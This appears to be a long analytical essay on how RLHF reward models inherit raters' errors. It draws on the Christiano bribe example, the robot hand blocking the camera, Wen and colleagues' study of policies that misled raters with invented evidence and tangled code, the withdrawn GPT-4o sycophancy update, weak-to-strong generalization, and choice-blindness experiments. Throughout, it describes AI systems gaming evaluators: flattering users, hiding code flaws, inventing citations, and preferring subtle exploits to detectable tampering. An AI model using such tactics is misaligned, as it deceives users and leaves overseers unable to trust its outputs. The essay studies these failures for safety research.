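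In 2015 Paul Christiano distinguished two things a network could learn from videos that people have labeled by content. It could learn to predict the label a person would give, or it could learn to connect videos to descriptions directly, roughly as a person's own brain does. The two networks would agree on ordinary videos. But if a video shows only the text "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple", a person might well take the money. The network that predicts people would then answer "apple", while the other would not. A powerful search for the video that scores highest as an apple would therefore find the bribe only if the scores came from the network that predicts people.

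Labels can't show whether a network predicts people or judges directly if they come only from cases where the two methods agree. Christiano thought that which one training produces might depend on the kind of simplicity it favors. Searching for the shortest program would tend to find a network that predicts people, while searching for small circuits, which can do only a limited amount of computation, would tend to find one that judges directly. Some machine-learning researchers are optimistic for a similar reason, since they think "answer as well as you can" is a simpler rule than "work out what the rater would say".

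A reward model that matches its raters on every possible input accepts bribes whenever they would, so it behaves like Christiano's first network. A reward model like the second network differs from its raters on bribes, which makes e larger but the outcome better.

The second kind would still share many human errors, though. A person can mistake a confident tone for knowledge in the course of judging, and a network that judges as people do may make the same mistake. Christiano's distinction helps most with exploits that act on the rater from outside the task, such as bribes and threats, and least with outputs that look better than they are.

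### The robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case of this kind in RLHF. The system, built with DeepMind, learned simulated tasks from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. But in a task where a robot was meant to grasp objects, the policy learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, which made it look as if the robot had picked the object up.

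The feedback was online, with raters comparing new clips throughout training. A reward model that copied the raters more accurately would not have helped, because the raters' own choices favored the trick. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge and reduced the raters' errors.

Developers discovered this exploit and stopped it with a single change to the display. This is only partly reassuring, because anyone who sees the scene from the side can tell that the hand is floating, and few judgments about a medical answer or a business plan can be checked so easily.

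### Approval without improvement

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF would teach a language model to mislead people without anyone intending it. They chose two tasks where they could check whether an answer was correct. One was the programming task described earlier, and the other was QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. For each QuALITY question, the policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and raters then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The official answers came from three to five people who had read the passages without a time limit.

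For the questions, the researchers trained the policy separately with two reward models. One learned from people's judgments of arguments about the same task, and the other from 38,716 general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. For programming, the check for the two simplest tests served as the reward.

They hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students who knew the programming language Python. They screened out careless applicants and paid more for correct judgments. The raters judged outputs the model wrote before and after training on a random sample of 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had written them.

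| Training setup | Rise in share of outputs that raters approved | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

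The policy's correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, so nearly all of the extra approval came without better work. The last column is the false positive rate on only the questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. In the first setup, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

The raters hadn't become lazier. They used the full three minutes on questions both times, and on programming they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors after training, depending on the setup, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

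The raters' written comments help explain how the policy misled them. Before training, the model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer. Afterward, it argued more consistently, quoted passages selectively and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. In programming, the trained policy wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so raters gave up on reading it and relied on tests. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a rater wrote, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one pair of wrong programs, the rater accepted the trained policy's version, which passed 26.8% of the official tests, but not the earlier model's, which passed 58.3%.

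Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness, replacing R with V. Correctness rose, so the models had room to improve. The share of wrong outputs that people approved rose much less than it had under R, so the misleading behavior seems to have come more from the reward signal than from reinforcement learning itself.

They then tried a method for detecting bad behavior from a network's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but did little better than guessing on these policies.

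This is good evidence that RLHF can increase raters' errors, even though the policy never trained on those raters' judgments. The exact rates are much less informative. Both language models had only 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A more capable policy would make fewer errors, but it would also argue for them more persuasively. The programming result depends on ten raters and a reward that the researchers designed to resemble people's own tests, and the increase in those raters' errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

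The time limit also matters, because an unhurried person might have caught much more. Raters had three minutes, but a QuALITY passage averages about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. However, the task-specific reward model had learned from people who worked without a time limit, and its policy still misled the hurried raters about as much as the other policy did.

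### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into the problem with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing an update to the model on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the model's responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

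A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The resulting model complimented users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

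Before release, the model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the model because of the positive signals from users. It changed its mind after watching real use for two days. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and said it would give more weight to testers' impressions when they conflict with quantitative results.

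In this real case, people's approval rose while quality, as the developer understood it, fell. The fall did not show up in the company's own metrics because they measured approval too. But people outside the group being exploited can sometimes see the problem. Expert testers sensed something in advance, and a broader review of the model's behavior exposed the problem within days. The case is weaker evidence about which signal was responsible, because OpenAI changed several things at once and presented its explanation as an early assessment.

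In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people comparing two answers chose the more sycophantic one only about half the time. One possible reason is that raters judging answers to someone else's question aren't the ones being flattered, whereas a ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up is. If so, a developer could remove some of the error by choosing raters who didn't ask the question.

Adding more kinds of rater may not be enough. The *Appendices* to a long essay on AI takeover consider whether people with different backgrounds and biases would cancel out one another's errors. A policy that didn't know whether a conservative or a liberal would judge it might give up some tricks that work on only one of them. But it could still guess from context who was likely to be judging. It could also use flattery, which the *Appendices* treat as a fairly universal tactic, and varying the raters doesn't reduce errors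 they all make.

### Whether networks ignore bad labels

Zack Davis offered several replies to Yudkowsky in an exchange with Wentworth. Both wrote as fictional characters, an optimist and a pessimist, and Wentworth warned that the character's opinions weren't always Wentworth's own.

Davis started by noting that neural networks tolerate a great deal of bad data. Researchers had trained networks to read handwritten digits using data with twenty random labels for every correct one. The networks still did well as long as the correct label was slightly more common than the most common wrong one. Davis asked why biased ratings should be catastrophic when such noisy labels do so little harm.

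The effect of raters' errors on a reward model depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose every card in a deck is a 0, and someone replaces a third of the cards with 1s before a network learns to predict the deck. If the replacements are in random places, the best guess for any position is still 0, so the network will be right about every card in the original deck. If every third card is a 1, the network will learn the pattern and be wrong about a third of the original deck. Raters' random errors are like the random replacements, whereas a taste for confident answers is a pattern the reward model can learn.

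In one version of the digit experiments, the wrong labels favored particular digits, but the correct label was always at least as common as any other. Wentworth noted that accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50% when one wrong label became as common as the correct one. Past that point, Wentworth expected accuracy to approach zero, since the network would be learning that most people call a 1 a 7. Another participant pointed out that accuracy had begun to fall earlier than Wentworth's explanation predicts, so something else was also lowering it. Nobody disputed that these experiments left out the cases item 20 is about, where most labelers are wrong in the same way.

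A more relevant test was an OpenAI experiment in which strong models were trained on a weaker model's answers. Using rough numbers from its charts, Wentworth estimated that on language tasks the weak model was right about 60% of the time and that the strong model repeated about 70% of its mistakes. On that estimate, the strong model was wrong about 34% of the time, and 28 of those 34 percentage points were repeats of the weak model's mistakes.

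Another participant objected that a strong model can repeat a weak model's error without having copied it. Some questions are hard for both models, so a strong model trained on correct answers would have made some of the same mistakes. Stronger models also repeated fewer of the weak model's errors, which counts against the idea that capable learners copy errors more faithfully. But the same participant was most worried by a result in the experiment's appendix, that strong models copied a great deal when the weak model's errors were easy to predict. Yudkowsky attributes predictable errors to human raters.

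### Why models don't bribe their raters

Davis next replied that existing models don't behave as the argument seems to imply. When Davis asked GPT-4 how a system could get better ratings, "Offering Incentives for Mislabeling" was seventh on its list of eight. So the model could describe the strategy, yet models didn't threaten or bribe their raters. Davis's explanation was that pretraining on human text supplies most of a model's abilities, and RLHF then adjusts its behavior a little, with a KL penalty to keep it close to the starting policy. Davis expected some flattery but thought it much less frightening than extortion, which would be a long way from that policy's behavior.

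Wentworth answered that models don't offer bribes because bribes don't work. Raters know the model can't pay or hurt them. Wentworth recalled a Boy Scouts exercise in which each person had to get a partner to open a closed fist. Threats and empty promises failed. As far as Wentworth remembered, only two people succeeded. One handed over a dollar, and the other was Wentworth, who tricked the partner into thinking the exercise had ended. Training that rewards whatever gets a good rating should therefore produce trickery and few bribes or threats.

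The *Appendices* add a reason for a capable system to prefer subtle methods. People who discovered that it had tampered with the rating software would be alarmed, and would probably mark the tampering down heavily or retrain the system. Subtly playing to raters' biases is safer for the system, because raters may not recognize this as bad even when they see it.

Wentworth listed examples of exploits that would be hard to notice. If raters and developers share a false belief, a policy gets more reward by repeating it, even if its training data contained the truth. If nobody checks references, inventing detailed citations also increases its reward. Advice that works now but does harm decades later scores well because raters judge an answer within minutes. Wentworth compared this to leaded gasoline.

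So the absence of bribes is weak evidence that raters are hard to exploit, because anyone would recognize a bribe and bribes wouldn't have worked at the time.

Davis also pointed to Stiennon and colleagues' summarization experiment, where a strong KL penalty kept the policy's summaries good and a weak one let them degenerate. Wentworth replied that the experiment measured quality by human preferences, so it could show the policy exploiting the reward model, but any exploit that also fooled the raters would have counted as an improvement.

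The penalty mainly keeps rare exploits rare, so it may help prevent attempts to bribe raters. But flattery, confident guesses and selective evidence are common in human writing, so a policy can produce more of them with little KL divergence. In the citation example above, the policy goes from inventing citations half the time to inventing them 98% of the time with a KL divergence of only about 0.6, compared with 3.8 in Stiennon and colleagues' most cautious run.

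### What remains of the argument

The evidence on label noise that Davis cites addresses random mistakes and biased mistakes that only a minority of raters make. The KL penalty and the lack of bribes are reasons not to expect bizarre exploits soon. None of these replies addresses a mistake that most raters make about an ordinary-looking answer.

Davis's reply to Yudkowsky's conclusion was stronger than his reply to the claim that errors get learned. Yudkowsky describes a system that perfectly maximizes ratings. Davis held that RLHF makes a system more likely to repeat behavior that earned reward, which differs from creating a system that plans how to get reward. People can avoid heroin, for example, because they don't want to come to crave it. If developers reward mostly good behavior early on, the system may turn out basically helpful, and developers can then use it to avoid later mistakes.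 On this view, raters' errors would produce flattery and overconfidence, which developers could study and fix.

Wentworth doubted that developers would notice the failures in time. Repeated testing and repair work well when a failure is visible, but Wentworth thought the process typically breaks down because nobody notices the problem. The robot hand and the GPT-4o update support Davis's view, since people noticed both failures and responded quickly. The case of the programming raters supports Wentworth's, because only the official tests revealed that the raters' approval meant little. A developer without those tests would have seen rising approval and concluded that the model was improving.

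### When the policy outgrows its raters

The value of h, treated as fixed so far, depends on the outputs that the policy can produce. In Wen and colleagues' study, the same raters made more errors after the policy was trained because its outputs had changed. Measuring raters on an early policy's outputs therefore tends to understate how much a later policy can gain from their errors.

A commenter on the exchange between Davis and Wentworth gave the example of training a superhuman programmer by penalizing it for each security flaw that people find in its code. At first, the best way to score well is to write secure code. Once the system can write flaws that people can't find, the reward no longer favors secure code over code with well-hidden flaws.

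Some invented numbers show how the incentive can flip. Suppose secure code takes extra work, which leaves less room for features that raters like, so it earns 9 points. Code with a hidden flaw earns 10 points, minus 5 if the rater finds the flaw. If raters find the flaw with probability q, flawed code earns 10 − 5q on average:

| Chance that raters find the flaw | Average score of flawed code | Average score of secure code |
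|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.5 | 9 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 9 |
| 20% | 9.0 | 9 |
| 5% | 9.75 | 9 |

Below 20%, training favors the flawed code because the policy has become able to write code that the raters can't judge. The raters are no less careful than before, and the reward model still copies them exactly.

This happens faster in some fields than in others. Checking a solution can be much easier than finding it, and in mathematics a person can verify a proof that no person could have discovered. The *Appendices* say that demonstrations are unusually easy and decisive in mathematics and physics, but that evidence in policy, economics and parts of biology leaves far more room for interpretation, and that people can also be wrong about what counts as good evidence. If the Catholic Church had trained an AI system in the 1400s, with the best scholars of the day as its raters, the system would have earned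 more reward by appealing to scripture and papal authority than by arguing from observation. Replacing those scholars with better ones would have moved the limit but not removed it, because some group of raters always has to be the last.

Tyre asked Wentworth whether the problem would disappear if raters knew everything. Wentworth said it largely would, because a system could no longer gain by pleasing raters at the expense of what they wanted, although its behavior outside training would still be uncertain. Tyre then suggested a weaker condition, that raters know everything the AI system knows. Wentworth thought that might be enough to make ratings safe, but expected other problems to remain, such as harmful consequences the system never considered. Ordinary raters come closest to meeting Tyre's weaker condition when the policy knows less than they do, and they move further from it as the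 policy learns things they don't know.

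## How a copy can be harder to fool than its raters

A perfect copy of the raters' average judgment repeats every mistake that most raters share. But it can avoid the mistakes that individual raters make by chance, so it can judge outputs better than a typical rater. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers have both found copies that do this. It is less clear that such copies are harder to fool, because an evaluator can be more accurate than a person on ordinary cases and still do worse against a search for outputs that exploit its mistakes.

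### What averaging removes

Suppose an answer deserves 6 points out of 10. A rater at the end of a long shift would give it 4, and one who has just read several bad answers would give it 8. But both raters add a point because the answer sounds confident, so they record 5 and 9. The average is 7, a point too high, because averaging cancelled their random errors but not the systematic error they shared.

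A reward model learns something close to this average even when each answer gets only one rating. The text of an answer doesn't show whether its rater was tired, so the network can't learn to predict errors caused by tiredness, but it can learn that confident answers get an extra point. Over thousands of ratings of similar answers, the random errors largely cancel, while the errors about confidence remain because they all push the network's predictions in the same direction.

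A worked example shows how much this helps. Suppose each output has a true quality V, a bias B that all raters share, and a random error ε, all independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One rater scores an output V + B + ε, while a perfect model of the average rater scores it V + B. Someone draws 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on average. One rater's scores have a variance of 3, so the winning score averages 2.51 × √3, or about 4.34. V, B and ε contribute equally to the variance, so each supplies a third of the winning score, and the expected true quality is 1.45. For the perfect model, the winning score averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55, and V supplies half of it, 1.77. Larger batches follow the same rule:

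| Outputs to choose from | Picked by one rater | Picked by a perfect model of the average rater | Picked by true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.45 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 2.22 | 2.72 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.81 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

With 100 outputs, the single rater loses 1.06 points of true quality and the perfect model loses 0.73. The perfect model's loss comes entirely from the shared bias, which adding raters can't reduce. Averaging three raters gives a true quality of 1.64 and averaging ten gives 1.73, but no number of raters gets past 1.77. Halving the standard deviation of the shared bias would raise that limit to 2.24.

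A real reward model also adds errors of its own. If these are normal, independent of everything else and half as large as the raters' random errors, the expected quality is 1.67, the same as from averaging four raters. If they are as large as the random errors, the expected quality is 1.45, no better than from a single rater. So in this example, a copy beats one rater only if fitting it adds less error than averaging removes.

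The advantage is also smaller in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N. A policy writes similar outputs many times, so live raters' random errors would mostly cancel over a long training run, although the run would need many more ratings.

### Errors with heavy tails

The normal distribution makes very large errors almost impossible. An error of more than 5 standard deviations in one direction occurs about once in 3.5 million outputs. Suppose instead that the shared bias has a heavy tail, with a 1/b² chance of exceeding any b above 1. Then one output in 25 has a bias above 5, and one in 10,000 has a bias above 100.

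Among 10,000 outputs, the largest bias would typically be a little over 100, while the best true quality would still be about 3.85. The output with the highest score is then almost always the one with the largest bias. Its expected true quality is close to 0, no better than a random output's, whereas with normal errors it would have been 2.72. This happens with both the single rater and the perfect model. Kwa and colleagues found that heavy-tailed errors make the same difference for policies trained with a KL penalty, but they measured the tails of reward models, and the errors that people share could be distributed differently.

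If only the random errors have a heavy tail, the copy's advantage grows. A single rater who occasionally gives a wildly high score will pick whichever output received the highest one, while averaging many ratings dilutes such scores. The dilution may be slow, and it fails entirely for the most extreme distributions. For example, the average of any number of errors from a Cauchy distribution is as spread out as a single error. Collecting comparisons instead of scores limits the problem, because a rater who is badly wrong about a pair can only cast one vote for the worse answer.

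### Formulas that beat the judges they copy

Psychologists studied copies of human judges long before reward models existed. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists, who had each judged from personality-test profiles how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, 861 psychiatric patients seemed. Goldberg could check these ratings against diagnoses that hospitals and clinics had already made. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from 11 test scales, without using the diagnoses.

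Of the 29 formulas, 25 matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's correlated 0.31. When Goldberg built the formulas from only 86 profiles and compared them with the psychologists on the other 775, the formulas were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

Goldberg explained the result with an equation from earlier research on judgment:

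judge's accuracy = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

formula's accuracy = G · R_e

R_e measures how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses, and R_s measures how well a linear formula predicts the judge. G measures how closely those two formulas agree. C reflects any correct insight that the judge has and a linear formula misses. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The formula that predicts the psychologist therefore has an accuracy of 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. Inconsistency reduces the psychologist's own accuracy to 77% of that, about 0.24, and insight adds less than 0.05.

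Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to it correlated slightly less, at 0.33. This is expected from the worked example, since averaging removes the random error and leaves little for a copy to remove.

Later work generalized the finding. Dawes's 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, presents evidence that even crude formulas beat clinical intuition at numerical prediction, whether their weights are equal or taken from a judge's own predictions. Camerer's *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981) concludes that replacing a judge with a model of that judge will improve judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000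 judgments. People's judgments had an average correlation of 0.55 with the truth, compared with an estimated 0.64 for models of those people. The models' lead was larger when the judges were inconsistent and the outcome was predictable, and smaller when the judges were experienced.

A model that copies its raters also copies any misconception they share. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020) describes how a researcher named Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn. The experts largely agreed, and a model of the typical expert correlated closely with their ratings but only slightly with the actual yield. The model showed that the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear, much as many reward models give too much weight to the length of an answer.

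All of these comparisons measure accuracy on cases that nobody designed to mislead the formula. A farmer paid according to the corn model would start breeding longer ears, whether or not they held more kernels. The experts also favored long ears, but they would presumably give a low rating to a meter-long cob with no kernels, while a linear formula with a positive weight on length would score it higher than any real ear. So a formula can be more accurate than its judge on the corn that farmers normally grow and still be much easier to exploit.

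### Chess players and the majority vote

Language models can outperform the people they imitate for the same reason. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to continue transcripts of online chess games. One model saw only games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models never saw a board or a statement of the rules. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three fixed levels.

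A model that plays each move as often as the players it imitates can't beat the best of them, because its average result is the average of theirs. Zhang and colleagues proved this for the general case. They then lowered the sampling temperature until the models nearly always played their most probable move, which works like a majority vote among the players. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 then reached a rating of about 1500.

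The gain came mostly from a few positions. For the weakest model, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the explanation that weaker players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different places. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outplay them. The researchers think this is because the stronger players' moves varied less from one player to another.

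Voting helps only when mistakes are scattered. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and 10% choose each of six bad ones. The vote always picks the best move, while a typical player finds it 40% of the time. But if the other 60% all fall for the same trap, the vote always picks the bad move and does worse than a typical player. Training hard against a reward model can similarly turn a 60% preference for invented citations into a policy that invents them 98% of the time.

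Stockfish played its normal game and didn't look for weaknesses in these models, so the ratings are evidence of skill, not of resistance to attack. The Go program KataGo is far stronger, yet it was vulnerable to an adversary trained to beat it. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as the removal of errors and present no evidence that a model could find solutions that a human expert could not.

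### Strong students with weak supervisors

The experiment on label errors that Davis and Wentworth argued about, from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), addresses reward models more directly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained a small language model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included, and compared it with the same large model trained on correct labels. Suppose the small model gets 60% right, and the large model gets 90% with correct labels and 75% with the small model's labels. The large model has then recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%.

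Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On language tasks, a model at the level of GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. Also rewarding the student for trusting its own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. In predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, as a reward model does, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and rarely more than 20%. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy at this task often rose early in training and then fell, as the student started to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes.

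Burns and colleagues tested why the results differed by making supervisors with different kinds of error, using a set of science questions:

- They limited one supervisor to some of the features available to the student, so that the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. The student barely improved on it.
- They made another set of labels by flipping correct ones at random until the share of errors matched. The student became much more accurate than its labels.
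- They added random flips to the labels of a supervisor of the first kind. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips.

As in the worked example, the student in the last result removed the random error and kept the systematic error. In an extreme version, the researchers added to every question a sentence stating the supervisor's answer, which made copying trivial. The share of the gap that students recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

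The large models in the main experiments were fairly bad at reproducing a small model's mistakes, and larger ones reproduced fewer of them. These results may not carry over to human raters, because Burns and colleagues expect future models to represent human behavior in detail, which would make human errors easier to imitate than a small model's.

Later theoretical work also finds that a student gains by failing to learn its supervisor's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cites a proof by Lang and colleagues that covers students unable to fit those mistakes. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier explanations require that the student have more capacity than its supervisor, be more strongly regularized (held back from fitting its data too closely), or stop training before it absorbs the errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations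 of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training the student for too long. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) adds that two equally accurate supervisors can differ greatly in how useful they are to the same student, because students pick up only some of a supervisor's errors.

The gains may not hold when the inputs change, as happens when a policy starts writing new kinds of answers. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that students trained in the plain way often did worse than their supervisors on unfamiliar data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used one preference dataset to train 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, then tested them on other datasets that were also about helpfulness or harmlessness. One plainly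 trained student beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on the dataset it had learned from but by only 0.52 points on another.

Le and colleagues improved this by penalizing the student for moving its internal representations far from those of the pretrained model. Their method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. Even so, one student that had gained slightly on familiar data was 2.61 points less accurate than its weak supervisor on a different dataset. These shifts came from switching datasets. A policy trained against the reward model would shift the data toward the reward model's errors, which should be harder to withstand.

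*Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict which of the weak supervisor's labels are correct, so that the student can learn from those alone. Training this network requires examples with correct labels. Developers have these for mathematics problems, but when the question is whether an answer is honest or wise, there may be no label more reliable than the raters' own.

None of these results settles whether a student is harder to exploit than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning step and treated accuracy as the goal. Their wider plan explicitly assumes that what students learn either withstands optimization or doesn't have to withstand it.

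### Choices that raters don't remember making

Averaging out random errors works only if raters have a stable judgment underneath them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) questions whether they do. The study borrows a method from psychology called choice blindness, in which researchers secretly swap a person's choice and see whether the person notices. In the original experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the photograph they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

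Wu had 50 online participants compare 20 pairs of AI answers each, as raters do in RLHF. After some choices, participants saw a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked for a reason. Four times per participant, it was the answer they had rejected.

Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had preferred an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. In 21% of swaps, participants gave reasons that fit only the swapped answer. In another 34.5%, the reasons fit the answer they had originally chosen, although they hadn't objected to the swap. Most of the other reasons were too vague to fit either answer in particular.

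The result shows that people often fail to remember or defend a choice between two unfamiliar texts. It doesn't show that 91% of ratings are wrong, because the swap came after the participant had chosen. Participants also saw one answer without the other, which made the swap harder to spot. More direct evidence of unstable ratings is that participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic, and Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the dataset's raters about 63% of the time.

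Wu then ran the same test on fifteen language models acting as judges, each with 200 pairs. After a model had chosen an answer and explained why, Wu told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models corrected this almost every time, and the other six accepted the false statement in 4.1% to 33% of cases. Some of the corrections depended on the model's explanation being visible in the conversation. When Wu had the models give only their choice, the share of false statements DeepSeek-R1 accepted rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

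Social pressure worked much better. Wu correctly reminded the models which answer they had chosen, but said the other was much better and they should reconsider. The median model switched answers 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen of the fifteen models, because a coding error spoiled the condition for the other two. The fifteen included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

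In the last experiment, Wu trained reward models on 160,800 HH-RLHF comparisons after swapping some of the labels at random. One network had 86 million parameters and the other 2 billion. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, which Wu treats as the strength of the reward signal, fell by half when 16.3% of labels were swapped for the smaller network and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy barely changed. The smaller network gave these results:

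| Labels swapped at random | Fall in accuracy on test pairs | Test pairs where the preference reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The Bradley–Terry formula explains why the two measures can change by different amounts. If raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, a perfect fit scores A higher by ln 4, or 1.39 points. Swapping 22% of the labels lowers the observed preference to 67% and the gap to 0.69, about half. A still scores higher, so the accuracy of a perfect fit stays the same. An imperfect network loses some accuracy, because its own errors stay the same size while the signal from the raters shrinks. Wu found that scores depended more on length as corruption increased. Even when half of the labels were swapped, which left them with no information, the networks ranked longer answers higher.

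To see how this affects selection, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and let each corrupted reward model pick among them. Wu then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels, as a stand-in for true quality. When half the labels were swapped, the picks were no better than random answers, even though the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. Because Wu measured quality with another reward model and trained no policy, this only approximates the effect on real training.

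Which labels are wrong matters more than how many. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller network reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs, twice as many as when 30% of labels were swapped at random. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps reversed 23%. Consistently mislabeling close comparisons is a systematic error, which averaging can't remove. Wu's model judges were also easiest to talk out of their weakest preferences. If people are the same, their errors would be concentrated in close comparisons, where they do the most damage. But Wu swapped these labels deliberately and didn't measure how often raters get close comparisons wrong.

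### Correcting for biases that developers can name

If developers know how raters go wrong, they can try to correct the ratings before fitting the reward model. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by adding a number β to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(x) − r(y)))

This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. It describes how reliably a choice reflects the rater's real preference. At β = 0, raters choose at random and a choice tells the reward model nothing. Developers usually use one value for all ratings. Horter and colleagues give each rating its own value, using a language model that estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias:

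β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − D))

When D is well below the threshold θ, β is close to 1 and the rating counts almost fully, and when D is well above θ, β is close to 0. The constant k sets how sharply β falls between the two.

Suppose 75% of raters prefer a biased answer and 25% prefer the correct one. An ordinary fit scores the biased answer ln 3, or about 1.10 points, higher. If the judge spots the bias and assigns a β of 0.1 to ratings that favor the biased answer and 0.9 to the rest, the best fit scores the correct answer about 1.7 points higher.

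The researchers tested the method on questions that psychologists use to reveal biases. In one example, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The larger of the two datasets had about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. The researchers simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one.

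A policy trained on these ratings in the usual way chose the correct answer about 1.7% of the time. The method raised this to 67.6%, compared with 42.4% for the model before training. It worked only where the judge could recognize the bias. The method improved results by more than 80 points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four that the judge detected less than 55% of the time. It also beat ordinary training on a smaller dataset, but that test had only 21 questions.

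The method requires a list of biases, a judge that can recognize each of them from the text, and questions with answers that count as correct. The researchers needed 20 labeled examples of each bias to find the biases on which the judge's verdicts were backward, and they used known answers to set k and θ. Their simulated raters had exactly the biases the judge was looking for. Real raters mix several biases with honest disagreement, and a judge might mark down an unusual but sincere preference. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people said they wanted could be paternalistic.

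This makes the method a weaker defense against a policy that learns to mislead raters. Wen and colleagues' policy wrote flawed programs that passed every test the raters tried. A judge could mark down approvals of such programs only if it could find flaws the raters missed, and a developer with such a judge could have it grade the programs directly. The method is better suited to familiar errors that a model can spot more reliably than a hurried person can.

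### What an attacker can do to a person and to a copy

A corrected or averaged copy of the raters may be more accurate than they are, but a policy can also exploit it in ways that would be impossible with people.

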